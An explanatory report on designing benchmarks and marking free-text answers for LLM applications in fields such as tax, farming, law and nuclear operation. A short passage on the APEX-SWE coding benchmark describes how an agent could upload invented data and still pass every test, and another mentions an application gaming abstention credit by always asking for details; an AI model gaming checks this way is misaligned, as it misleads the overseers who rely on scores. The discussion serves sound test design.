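# Building benchmarks for language model applications in sectors without test sets, and judging free-text answers

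## What does it mean to mark a free-text answer?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for such a program, with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare different systems or versions of the same system. Many well-known benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, which software can mark in seconds. But the products that firms and public bodies build on language models mostly reply in prose. A farmer who asks whether it is too late to spray, or a taxpayer who asks when to sell, gets a few paragraphs back. Before anyone can score those paragraphs, someone has to decide what a good answer should contain and how to check for it.

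### The parts of a benchmark

*Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), likens benchmarking to setting an exam. An exam has a question paper, often with an answer key, as well as a grading scale and a teacher who grades the answers. Most benchmarks have these parts, whatever they are called.

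A benchmark item is a single question or task, plus any material the marker needs to judge the reply, such as a client's file or a contract. The marker is the person or program that checks the reply against an answer key, which is either a reference answer or a rubric. A reference answer is one that experts have written or approved, and the marker compares the new answer with it. A rubric is a list of criteria that an answer either meets or fails to meet. The scoring rule turns the marker's verdicts into a score for each item and then for the whole benchmark.

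The scoring rule looks like bookkeeping, yet it can reverse a ranking. *GDP.pdf* (2026), a benchmark of professional questions about PDF documents, pairs each question with an expert rubric and has two scoring rules for the same marks. The marker gives each criterion a 1 or a 0. If item *i* has $K_i$ criteria and $g_{ij}$ is the mark on criterion *j*, the item's score is the share of criteria met:

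$$s_i = \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{j=1}^{K_i} g_{ij}$$

The stricter rule gives the item a 1 if every mark is a 1, and a 0 otherwise. Under either rule, the benchmark score is the average over all items. The choice of rule can reverse the ranking of two systems even when the marks stay the same. Suppose two systems answer four items with ten criteria each. System A meets nine criteria on every item, while System B meets all ten on two items and five on the other two. A ranks higher by average share, with 90% against 75%, but B ranks higher by strict pass rate, with 50% against zero. *GDP.pdf* ranks models by the strict rate and keeps the average share for closer analysis.

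None of this helps if the item is vague. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests a test in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*: two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes. It also advises writing at least one answer that passes every check, to prove that the item is solvable and the marking works as intended.

### Testing a model and testing an application

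A score applies to whatever produced the answers, which can be a bare model or an application. An application is the system people use, made up of the model and its instructions, documents, tools and safeguards. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, compares the model to an engine and the application to the complete product around it.

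In a typical application, a filter screens the user's message before it reaches the model. A system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, sets the tone and limits of the reply. A search step may fetch passages from a document store and add them to the model's input, and another filter may check the reply before the user sees it. Each of these components can make the answer better or worse than the model would have given alone. For example, if a tax service's document store still holds last year's guidance, a model that would have given the right threshold unaided may give the wrong one and cite a source for it.

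This is why a high rank on a public leaderboard does not show that a product is fit for use. The same weakness also leads to different errors in each setting. In Singapore AISI's example, a general-purpose model that makes things up may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy that a customer may act on.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology took the application as its object in a pilot that NIST (2025) reported. It tested each application with a fixed list of prompts, with people who tried to break its safeguards, and with ordinary users in realistic settings. A benchmark corresponds to the fixed list. (NIST labels that part "model testing", confusingly, since the thing under test was still an application.)

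Marking the final answer shows whether the application worked, but often not why it failed. IMDA compares an application that looks things up to a student in an open-book exam, who can go wrong by opening the wrong chapter or by misreading the right one. The application may also fetch irrelevant documents and still produce the right answer by luck. Users have little reason to care which part failed, but the team repairing the application needs to know, so it will need to inspect the parts separately.

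### Closed formats and prose

Software can check some answers by rule. It can compare a multiple-choice answer with the key, check whether a number falls within the permitted margin, or run a piece of code against its tests. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out that once people have agreed on the labels and the measure, two evaluators will calculate the same accuracy from the same predictions.

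Despite that agreement, the verdict can be wrong, because the key may contain an error or the rule may not allow for an answer its writer did not foresee. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, though its solution served the customer better than the expected one. Still, anyone who reruns a closed test on the same answers will get the same marks, and can dispute the key separately.

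NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an open-ended evaluation as one with many possible correct responses. (NAAIMES is a network of government bodies that work on measuring AI.) Even very short answers can be difficult to mark automatically. "Madison" and "The capital is Madison" can both answer the same question correctly, as Raschka notes, but a program that compares them letter by letter will treat them as different.

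In longer answers, partial correctness is a bigger problem than wording. One of IMDA's examples is a shop's reply about returning wireless headphones. It contains five statements: the customer can have a refund, must return the headphones within 14 days, pays for the shipping, will get the full amount, and will have it within five to seven business days. Each is an atomic fact, a single statement that a marker can check by itself. To extend the example, suppose the shop actually allows 30 days and requires the original box. The reply then has four true statements and one false one, and leaves out a condition, so neither "right" nor "wrong" describes it well. A mark of four out of five doesn't help much either, because it gives the false deadline the same weight as the shipping costs and doesn't reflect the missing box requirement.

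Raschka makes a similar point about summaries. A summary may be accurate but omit the report's main limitation, or be concise and well structured but misstate a figure. Averaging scores for several qualities can hide a flaw that should disqualify the answer, so he prefers to keep the scores separate and add explicit checks for errors that good style cannot offset.

### Correct, reasonable and complete

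Three of those qualities matter in almost any professional field. An answer is correct when its statements are true and apply to the case in hand. It is reasonable when a competent professional could defend it, even if another would have answered differently. It is complete when it includes everything the person asking needed to know. An answer can have one of these qualities and lack another, as happened in a tax case.

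The case comes from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), whose tax edition appeared on October 27. It contains 50 assignments for AI agents, applications that use tools to work through a task in several steps. Tax experts wrote the client records, the expected outcomes and the marking criteria, and an attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. Surge AI sells data for training and testing models. Its 2024 revenue was over $1 billion and its clients included Google and OpenAI, according to the Reuters report *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* (Vinn and Hu, 2025). It also built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-style maths problems, for OpenAI, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer. Surge AI therefore has a commercial interest in AI developers concluding that they need more tests by experts, and it chooses which failures to publicise. However, the tax rule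 behind this failure is public.

Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether closing its sale in October 2026 or in January 2027 would be better for her US taxes. Under the rule in the IRS's *Sale of residence*, a seller can keep up to $250,000 of the gain out of taxable income if, during the five years that end on the day of the sale, she owned the home for at least two years and lived in it as her main home for at least two years.

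The agent correctly concluded that a sale in either October 2026 or January 2027 would satisfy the residence requirement. If Anna lived in the condo continuously until the end of August 2024, the five-year window for an October 2026 sale starts in October 2021 and includes about 34 months of residence. For a January 2027 sale, it includes about 31. Each month of delay removes another month, until exactly the required 24 remain at the end of August 2027. If Anna sells later than that, she can lose the exclusion. The agent did not mention this deadline, and missing it could cost her $37,500 on a gain of $250,000, using a 15% tax rate for illustration.

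The answer was correct on the point in question. To be correct, an answer must be true and must also apply to the person asking. The exclusion rises to $500,000 on most joint returns, for example, but an agent that quoted that figure to someone filing alone would have stated a real rule that did not apply to her.

The choice between the dates is a question of reasonableness. One adviser might favour October because it leaves more time if a buyer withdraws, and another might favour January because it moves the gain into the next tax year. Both could defend their advice, so a marker who accepted only one answer would be penalising a difference of professional opinion.

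Surge AI holds that a tax adviser should recognise consequential issues even when the client doesn't know to ask, and by that standard the answer was incomplete. On the other hand, Anna named two dates, both well before the deadline, and the agent dealt with both. IMDA also allows that the makers of a question-answering application may put correctness ahead of completeness, since users can always ask a further question. But that only helps users who can tell that something is missing. Anna had no reason to suspect a deadline, and an answer that approved both her dates was unlikely to make her look for one.

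A complete answer doesn't have to include everything that is true about the topic. The IRS page also explains that sellers cannot deduct a loss on their main home, but that is no use to a client who expects a gain. The deadline belongs in the answer because sales do get delayed and missing it would be expensive. Deciding what to include takes knowledge of the field and of the client, and the user often cannot do it. NIST's questionnaire for its testers sensibly had separate seven-point scales for "accurate" and "complete", but Anna could have given the agent top marks on both.

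### Three markers, one answer

Suppose three markers receive the agent's answer. One checks only the conclusion. The key reads "either date qualifies" and the agent reached the same result, so the answer gets full marks. This method is quick, and two markers who use it will rarely disagree. A multiple-choice test would also score only the conclusion.

Another marker checks each statement. She might list the two-out-of-five-years rule, the $250,000 limit, and the conclusions about October and January, look each one up, find them all true, and also give the answer full marks. Her method is more thorough and would have caught a wrong figure in the middle of a sound argument, but it misses omissions because she checks only what the answer states. She could also take each statement in a reference answer and look for it in the agent's text. That would reveal the missing deadline, if the expert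 who wrote the reference had thought of it.

The last marker asks what the client needed to decide safely. He marks the answer down because the advice holds only while the sale stays roughly on schedule. The penalty depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the agent fails only the deadline criterion. If there are ten criteria, it scores 90% by average share but fails under a 95% threshold. If there are twenty, all weighted equally, it scores 95% and passes.

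All three markers can apply their methods correctly and still disagree about the result, because they are measuring different things. The item's writer largely decides which one the benchmark will measure, well before there are any answers to mark.

### Who or what does the marking

Experts can read each answer and judge it against a reference answer, a rubric or their own knowledge. Matching software compares the answer with a reference by a fixed procedure, such as counting the words they share. An LLM judge is a language model that marks another system's answers, usually using a reference answer or a rubric.

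Teams often turn away from expert marking because there are too many answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put 737 free-text items to 15 models, producing 11,055 answers, and treats automatic scoring as a practical necessity at that scale. NAAIMES warns that the decision to automate can itself skew a benchmark towards whatever machines score easily. For example, a team that wanted cheap, repeatable marking could turn Anna's question into a multiple-choice one with the options October, January, either and neither. The agent would correctly pick "either", but the question would no longer test the August deadline. NAAIMES advises evaluators to make the decision to automate explicitly and to check a sample of automatic marks against human ones.

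## Why do so many sectors have no standard test set?

The temptation to ask only what a machine can mark leads test writers to pass over whole professions as well as single questions. A team that builds coding tools has dozens of public benchmarks, but a tax office or a farm advisory service may find none that fits its work and have to write its own. Several researchers tried to measure this imbalance in 2026, and their counts all show large gaps, though each count leaves out tests that are relevant to this report.

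### How large is the gap?

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 AI agent benchmarks to O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the work they involve. Computing and mathematics dominated, although they account for only 7.6% of US employment. Management got 1.4% of the matched examples, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and legal work 0.3%. Yet the same team estimates that 88% of the work in management, 71% in architecture and engineering, and 70% in law is done on a computer. Money doesn't explain the imbalance either. According to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, US employers pay managers about $1.33 trillion a year and computing staff $564 billion.

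To do the matching, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 each task description with the O\*NET categories and asked it to pick every category that applied. They used 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks, because they sampled the larger benchmarks in batches of five tasks and stopped when new batches added almost no new categories. GPT-5 found an occupational category for 91.2% of the tasks used.

The paper gives two accounts of how people checked the model's matches. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 examples, and their agreement with the model was 90.9% for occupations. In the appendix, three graduate students graded 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92% of the time. Roughly one match in ten is therefore open to dispute. Some disputes have no right answer, since building a music recommendation system, for example, could count as media work or as computing. Errors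 at that rate hardly affect computing's lead, but they could easily double or halve the figure for law, which is based on fewer than 60 examples.

The 0.3% figure for law comes from a count of agent benchmarks only. *Pre-Flight* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for aviation, points out that law and medicine have well-known question-and-answer tests, LegalBench and MedQA, while aviation had no open equivalent. Neither test is among the 43 benchmarks counted. The 0.3% therefore means that hardly anyone has published tests of agents doing legal work. Wang and colleagues accept that many fields that look neglected have good tests of simpler subtasks.

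Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* applies a similar method to 29 benchmarks. It counts a task as covered if at least five benchmark prompts address it, and an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks is. Only 208 of 923 occupations and 924 of 18,797 tasks (about 5%) were covered. Coverage was low for healthcare practitioners, at 12 of 89 occupations, and high for legal work, at five of seven. The legal result is consistent with the 0.3% because the threshold is low. O\*NET lists 22 tasks for lawyers, and five prompts on any one of them are enough for the whole occupation to count. Mercor notes that the benchmarks barely touch the work of legal secretaries and court clerks.

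Mercor sells expert-made evaluations and training data to AI developers. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that it had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation and was taking the same services to other businesses. It therefore profits when readers conclude that most of the economy lacks tests. Mercor also chose the 29 benchmarks and included its own APEX series, which has some prompts that only Mercor can see. It does warn that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is, and it discloses that it left out benchmarks the best models have already mastered. It also left out benchmarks that ask a model to answer questions or advise a user, so even an excellent public test of a farm-advice chatbot would not have changed the map.

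In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, Hudson (2026) of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia sorted a wider set of 452 public benchmarks, including question-and-answer ones, into O\*NET's 41 general work activities. The seventeen activities with no benchmark were physical or managerial, such as operating vehicles, coaching staff and resolving conflicts.

The 24 activities with benchmarks look better served than they are, because a benchmark counts towards every activity it relates to. For example, a test of factual recall counts as evidence about "Evaluating Information to Determine Compliance with Standards", although a compliance officer would want much more evidence than that. Hudson notes that few widely used benchmarks cover compliance reasoning, financial-crime investigation or Australian regulation.

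### Benchmark makers prefer answers they can check

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience", meaning that benchmark makers favour tasks that are simple to state and easy to verify. They inferred this from the imbalance itself and did not ask the makers, but it is plausible. Software can check code immediately, while the quality of a management decision may take months to show.

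Even teams that set out to fill a gap prefer questions with clear answers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from the Russian technology company Yandex, describes new tests in medicine and law. The team started from real users' queries and had experts look for mistakes in several models' answers. The experts then turned those mistakes into questions with unambiguous answers, so that an LLM judge could grade the responses reliably. This is a sensible way to get trustworthy marks, but it probably excludes queries on which two competent lawyers might disagree, and users presumably still ask those.

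Benchmarks of paid professional work have a milder form of the same problem. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them for the research group Epoch AI. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but found the tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. Someone had already defined the problem and gathered the material, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

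### Expert time is expensive

A company can compile a dataset from records it already has, but somebody has to write a benchmark. In *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026) argue that this takes a specialist who knows what a correct answer is, an engineer who can turn that judgement into a scoring rule, a statistician who can choose a representative set of questions, and a developer who can make the test run reliably. Very few people have all four skills, so an agronomist with excellent judgement may have no practical way to put it into a test. They are writing about Latin America, where they run a benchmark hub that they want others to join, and they offer no data on how many people tried to write a benchmark and gave up.

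Teams that have done this work point to the cost of using experts. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training AI models for specialist use, describes clinicians, financial analysts and lawyers as an "expensive, low-throughput resource". In nuclear engineering, experts wrote the 100 questions in an earlier benchmark, NuclearQA, by hand. *NuclearQAv2* (2026) attributes the small size of such tests to the need for experts to both write and mark them.

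Writing and checking 300 test questions would cost $45,000 to $54,000 at the rates in one job advertisement, assuming each question takes two hours to write and one hour for a second person to check. The advertisement, Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, offers $50 to $60 an hour for people to write research questions, answers and evaluation material. Applicants need postgraduate study or two to three years' experience, but no professional licence. A tax lawyer or reactor engineer would presumably cost far more. Yandex's procedure would also take more hours, because a second expert answers every question without seeing the first expert's answer, and a third steps in when the two disagree.

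A bank can afford to build a test set more easily than a farm advisory service can. The market as a whole has plenty of money, since Mercor reports paying its experts $4 million a day, but that money is spread unevenly. On Mercor's map, a task is more likely to be covered if it belongs to an occupation with a large total wage bill, while smaller, middle-income office jobs tend to be left uncovered.

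Spending on experts does seem to broaden a benchmark's coverage. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, describes OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, which draws on professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and covers 44 occupations. In Wang and colleagues' count, its 220 tasks covered 47.8% of the job categories, and no other benchmark covered more. WebShop, with 12,251 online shopping tasks, covered 8.7%.

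### The best material is confidential

The most realistic benchmark questions are in client files, patient records and plant logs, which their owners usually cannot publish. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, describe this problem in nuclear power. Much of what operators need to know is in regulatory filings, suppliers' manuals and utilities' own procedures, which are either proprietary or hard to find. Rules also often forbid utilities to send text about a plant to an outside AI provider, so a utility that wrote an excellent private test from its own procedures might still be unable to run it on most of the leading models.

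Banks have a similar problem. Hudson explains that before a bank can try a model on internal data, the model's provider has to pass security and supplier checks and agree to terms for handling the data. Many models come from providers with which the bank has no contract, and new models arrive so often that repeating this process for each one is hard to sustain. Hudson therefore recommends using public benchmarks to draw up a shortlist and writing a purpose-built test for the final choice. This is reasonable, but the bank still has to write the hardest test itself, and confidentiality will usually stop it from sharing it.

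### Answers depend on place, date and language

Even a well-made public test may not transfer to another region. Daniel and colleagues describe a model trained to recognise crop pests from European and North American photographs. It would return plausible names for the insects on a Colombian coffee plant, and without a local test nobody would notice the mistakes. Law also varies by country, so an American benchmark could hardly have replaced the Colombian law benchmark. Farm advice depends on location too, and the teams that test it have had to write their own questions.

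A benchmark for a regulated field also needs continual upkeep, because correct answers can change over time. The answer to Anna's tax question would have been different if she had asked about a sale in late 2027, and a change in the tax code could make the reference answer wrong. Hudson lists new products and new regulations among the reasons a bank has to keep revising its internal tests, and adds that organisations often underestimate this cost at the start.

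Translating an existing test set is of limited help. *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026) deals with Japan's technical standards for rivers and sediment control. The team generated its training questions automatically but wrote the test questions by hand, in eight categories that included dam maintenance and hazards. To earn the top mark, an answer had to be accurate and specific, with correct references to standards, chapter numbers or technical concepts. A translated American engineering test would not have helped, because the right answers were in the Japanese standards. Dialects divide the audience further. Daniel and colleagues, for example, want separate labels for Chilean and Colombian Spanish. Each division leaves fewer organisations to share the cost of a test.

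### Some tests exist but stay private

Some sectors have more tests than the public counts suggest, because companies keep theirs private, such as BigLaw Bench, a test of legal work, and Mercor's unpublished APEX prompts. A company may see its test as a commercial asset, but keeping it private also helps prevent contamination. Models learn from web text that may include published benchmarks, and a model that has seen the questions can score well without being able to handle new ones. *Pre-Flight* cites this problem as a reason to hold back part of a test.

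When a company keeps its test private, other teams cannot run it on their own applications, and customers cannot check whether the questions resemble their work. Daniel and colleagues hope that companies will publish internal tests in return for public credit. That may work for a test a company no longer needs, but credit seems a weak incentive to publish one that still helps it compete.

### Can professional exams fill the gap?

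Some professions already have a trusted test in their licensing exam. A regulator has written the questions, agreed on the answer key and set the pass mark, so a team could give the exam to a model as it is. Hwang and colleagues did this with the Generic Fundamentals Examination, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to test prospective reactor operators on engineering basics. Each exam has 50 four-choice questions, and candidates need at least 80% to pass. The team used the March exams from 2015 to 2021, one per year for each of two reactor types, which gave 14 exams and 697 usable questions.

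The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model small enough to run on a single workstation, because a utility could host it without sending data outside. As released, it answered 51.94% of the questions correctly and passed none of the 14 papers. The researchers then trained it on 3,577 other questions from the NRC's question banks, with explanations from a stronger model, and added a search step over government engineering handbooks. The improved system answered 79.77% of the questions correctly and passed eight papers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 76.6% to 82.6%, so the system's true level could be above or below the pass mark. The researchers note that nobody would consider a person who passed eight of 14 sittings reliably qualified.

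The scoring rule also affects which reactor type the system appears to handle better. It answered 80.23% of questions correctly on pressurized water reactors and 79.31% on boiling water reactors, but it passed three exam papers on the first type and five on the second. Hwang and colleagues prefer to count papers passed, because that is how the NRC judged people.

An exam result like this is useful because it shows how much of the tested knowledge a system can apply in the tested format, against a threshold that its developer did not choose. Contamination is a concern because the NRC took 40 of the 50 questions on each paper directly from its public banks. The team removed exact matches from its training material. When it also excluded 93 test questions that resembled training questions, the score changed only slightly, to 79.80%. That check does not cover the model's training before the team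 obtained it, but a model that had memorised the banks would probably have started well above 52%.

The exam covers only part of an operator's job. It has no questions on a particular plant's rules, technical specifications or emergency procedures. Human candidates take a separate written exam and an operating test on those, so the NRC never treated a pass in fundamentals as sufficient. The NRC ended the programme in 2022, so there will be no new papers. Many other lines of work, such as customer service, have no licensing exam to use as a test set.

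The model wrote an explanation for each multiple-choice answer, but the scoring software checked only the letter of the chosen option, so faulty reasoning got full credit if the letter was right. The team also did not measure how often the explanations contained invented facts. The four options helped the system too, because the search step used the whole question as its query, including the options. The search terms therefore always included the wording of the correct answer, which a user would not supply.

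A trainee might ask an assistant why a pump has started to vibrate. The exam would list four possible causes, one of them correct. The trainee has to describe the problem without that list, and also needs to know what to check first and which of the plant's procedures applies. The NRC's answer key doesn't cover any of that. To test the assistant, a team still has to find out what trainees ask and get an experienced operator to write down what a good answer would contain.

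## How do teams collect questions and write reference answers from nothing?

The team behind the pump assistant will waste less of operators' time if it decides what the score is for before asking them for questions, because a set written for one purpose may work badly for another. To choose between two models, the team needs questions hard enough to show a difference between them. To decide whether trainees should use the assistant at all, it needs questions like the ones trainees ask, including those where a wrong answer could hurt someone. To find out whether last week's change broke anything, it needs the same questions every week.

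### Write down what the score will check

Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose a one-page record with four entries: which work the benchmark represents, under what conditions the system does it, what the work must leave for the next person, and which part of that the score measures. The score often measures only part of what the next person needs. In one task from APEX-SWE, a coding benchmark, an agent has to write a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the list, so a script that uploaded invented users would pass. Hua and colleagues examined all 25 public tasks of this type and found that in 13 an agent could alter the source data and still pass every test.

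Prose answers leave the same kind of gap. If the marker checks only whether the pump assistant names the likely cause, the score doesn't cover the rest of its advice. The team can either add checks for that advice or make a narrower claim about the assistant. Both take much less work if the team notices the gap before the experts start writing.

### Where the questions come from

Most items start from user logs, experts' own knowledge or documents, and each source skews the test in a different direction.

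Logs contain people's own words, including vague and misspelt questions that no expert would write. But a product that hasn't launched has no logs, and logs from a launched one cover only its existing users and what they thought it could answer. The channel also affects whose questions are logged. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five farm-advice applications in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. WhatsApp worked well for younger and more digitally literate users, but the teams needed telephone lines to reach groups such as women farmers and the elderly. A test drawn only from WhatsApp messages would underrepresent the people who most needed the service.

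Experts can add rare but important questions, such as what to do when someone has swallowed pesticide. But they ask like experts, naming the disease correctly and mentioning the soil type without prompting, so an application may do well on their questions and badly on a farmer's version of the same ones. One remedy is to show draft questions to people who deal with the public. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) did this in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation. They consulted current and former election officials to make sure their test questions reflected what voters wanted to know.

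A question written from a manual or a regulation is easy to check because it comes with an answer and a citation, but it can only test what the document covers. Collis and colleagues found that most good, current farming material existed only in English, and that translating it could not make up for the crops and regional advice it lacked. If an application searches the same manuals that the test writers used, the test will leave out the many questions from real users that the manuals can't answer. Language models can now write questions from documents in bulk, which saves time, but these questions are also limited to what the documents cover.

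Making a skewed question set larger doesn't correct the skew. Five hundred questions about fertilising maize, for example, would measure little about the quality of other farming advice. In *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a specialist benchmark should cover the breadth of its field with little repetition, and that adding questions is not always the best way to improve it.

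### A farm-advice test with 114 questions

The five applications belonged to the AIEP initiative, which the Gates Foundation funded and the German development agency GIZ ran. Its teams had no good way to tell which language model gave the best farming advice, or whether a new model was worth installing. So the initiative worked with agronomists in Kenya and India to build a test of 114 questions in English. The agronomists selected some of the questions, and others were common among the 28,896 that users had asked the applications. The agronomists then wrote the reference answers. The initiative has kept the set private because it worries about contamination.

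It put the questions to several language models and asked the agronomists to rate the replies for factual correctness, comprehensiveness, relevance, actionability and intelligibility. They rated every model very highly, and the differences between models were not statistically significant.

This was good news about the models, but it didn't help anyone choose between them. The models may be equally good at such questions, the questions may have been too easy to expose a difference, or 114 may have been too few to detect one.

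Farmers who used the applications had more complaints. In a survey of over 800 of them, satisfaction was high, but those who wouldn't recommend a service most often said it wasn't complete or relevant enough. Of those who hadn't acted on the advice, half said they couldn't get or afford the inputs. An agronomist who marks a fertiliser recommendation as actionable can't tell whether the local shop stocks the product.

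The survey and the ratings can both be right, because the agronomists graded models and the farmers used applications. The English test also started from correct text, so it could not detect errors in the speech recognition and translation that many farmers' questions pass through. Collis and colleagues describe a Hindi speaker who says "mushraum", meaning mushroom. The software transcribes it as a similar-sounding word, translates that as "mosquitoes", and searches for the wrong thing.

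The initiative also looked for a cheaper substitute for the agronomists. It tried four measures that count the words or short phrases a reply shares with the reference answer, and a fifth, embedding similarity, that converts both texts into lists of numbers representing their meaning and compares the lists. It also had an LLM judge rate the replies. Various measures correlated significantly with the agronomists' ratings, but only the LLM judge reached even a low to medium correlation on more than one of the five qualities.

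The high ratings probably lowered all of these correlations, because when almost every reply gets a good mark, there is little variation for any measure to predict. The judge's average marks were close to the agronomists', though sometimes a little lower. Collis and colleagues conclude that a judge is a good substitute for experts when a broad assessment is enough, and suggest that it could make reference answers unnecessary for that purpose. This seems generous, because a judge that gave every reply a high mark without reading it would also have come close to the agronomists' averages. Collis and colleagues accept that telling similar models apart will take more precise questions and measures.

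### Questions without a single right answer

The agronomists also helped write multiple-choice questions, which are easier to mark but less like what farmers ask. The initiative had difficulty writing nontrivial questions with one correct answer regardless of context.

When a bean farmer in Kenya's Embu County asks when to plant, the right answer depends on the rain forecast and may change from one season to the next. The right amount of fertiliser depends on what grew on the plot before, how much the farmer has already applied, what she can afford and which government schemes she can use. If the question writer leaves out everything that depends on such details, only textbook facts remain. Adding the details to the question gives it a single answer but makes it unlike anything a farmer would send, and the details are often unavailable.

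Another option is to keep incomplete questions and test whether the model recognises that information is missing. In one benchmark of medical calculations, some questions could not be answered from the information given. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) recommends changing the reference answers to "not available" instead of deleting these questions, so that a model earns credit for declining to invent a figure. In the farm test, the reference answer to an incomplete fertiliser question could be a request for the missing facts, perhaps with safe general advice in the meantime.

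An application could exploit this by always asking for more details, which would soon annoy its users. The clinical paper also recommends that models rarely abstain on normal cases. A simple safeguard is to write two versions of each such item, one that leaves out the deciding fact, where the application should ask for it, and one that includes the fact, where the application should answer.

### What belongs in a reference answer

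Once the question is chosen, the expert has to decide how much the answer should include. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote full answers to their ordinary voter questions before marking any replies, and checked those answers against official election sites. Besides the basic fact, each reference answer contained the relevant deadlines, procedures, exceptions and possible changes in the law.

Under their marking scheme, a reply is incomplete if its main point is correct but a voter who followed it could still run into trouble, such as a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a wasted trip to the polling place. Writers in other fields can apply the same test by asking what could go wrong for the user if a reply left out a given statement. If nothing could, the statement is optional. Anna's August deadline would clearly be required under this test.

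Of the replies to ordinary voter questions in English, 29% were faulty. Outdated or inaccurate replies made up 12% of the total, and another 16% had the right core answer but were incomplete or unclear. An answer key that contained only the core answer would have missed this second group, which was more than half of the failures.

### Correcting drafts instead of writing from scratch

Full answers take a long time to write. Digital Green, a non-profit that took part in AIEP and runs the FarmerChat application, saves time by having experts correct a language model's drafts. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works.

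Software first groups farmers' real queries by similarity of meaning. About 20% of the query types account for 70% of the volume, so experts prioritize those. They also review unusual topics, low-confidence replies from the model, and queries that earlier reviewers flagged.

This is a sensible way to spend expert time, but the resulting mix no longer matches ordinary traffic. Suppose an application gets 95% on the common types, which make up 70% of traffic, and 60% on everything else. It would score 77.5% on a test with equal numbers of both, but $0.7 \times 95 + 0.3 \times 60 = 84.5\%$ when weighted by traffic. Both figures are valid, but only the second estimates performance on ordinary traffic, so the team should record how often each type occurs and report the two groups separately. The ISD test also uses an unrepresentative sample. De la Fuente and colleagues chose ten states partly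 because their election rules had changed or were in dispute, and they warn readers not to treat the results as a national average.

Digital Green's four reviewers have five to ten years' experience and speak Hindi and English. For each query, a reviewer rates the model's draft answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and relevance to the farmer's situation. The reviewer then marks the faulty passages and writes a corrected version, adding details such as locally approved pesticides or Bihar's planting dates. That version becomes the reference answer, which Digital Green later splits into atomic facts for scoring.

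To check its reviewers, the organisation has a second reviewer independently score 20% of the answers, chosen to cover different crops and types of question. If the two scores differ by more than one point on any quality, a senior agronomist decides. The team fills another 10% of each reviewer's queue with replies it has scored before, to see whether standards are drifting. This check misses consistent mistakes, because a reviewer who always approves the same wrong dose will pass it.

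Reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses, and less on choices such as organic or chemical pest control. Singh and colleagues attribute most of that disagreement to legitimate differences in method and region. When two approaches are sound, the reviewers record both, so a marker can accept either.

By early 2026 the reviewers had gone through more than 25,000 question-and-answer pairs from India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. The published experiments use 11,966 pairs from Bihar, mostly to train models. Some of those pairs would not suit western Kenya, which has different rice pests and pesticide rules.

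### Does the draft lead the expert?

An expert who starts from a draft may accept too much of it because of anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to whatever they saw first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions influenced crowdworkers labelling deliberately ambiguous material. The paper notes that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to sway, and leaves open whether specialists would be more willing to overrule the model.

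An agronomist reviewing a draft would probably notice a dose ten times too high. Omissions are harder to spot, because a draft with a missing warning reads as smoothly as a complete one.

Digital Green's figures weakly suggest that its experts did more than approve drafts. GPT-4o, without extra training, produced only 28.5% of the facts in the reference answers. If the experts had mostly accepted drafts from a similar model, the overlap should have been larger. But the drafts may have come from an application with its own document store, which would also explain the low overlap.

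Two reviewers who read the same draft can miss the same omission, so their agreement doesn't show that the answer is complete. A team could test for anchoring by having some experts answer 50 questions unaided while others correct drafts for the same questions, then comparing what each group left out. Yandex avoids the problem by having a second expert answer without seeing the first answer, but this costs more.

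### Finding mistakes in the key

Published answer keys contain enough mistakes to change results. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and retested eight models. Their accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the items that had been faulty.

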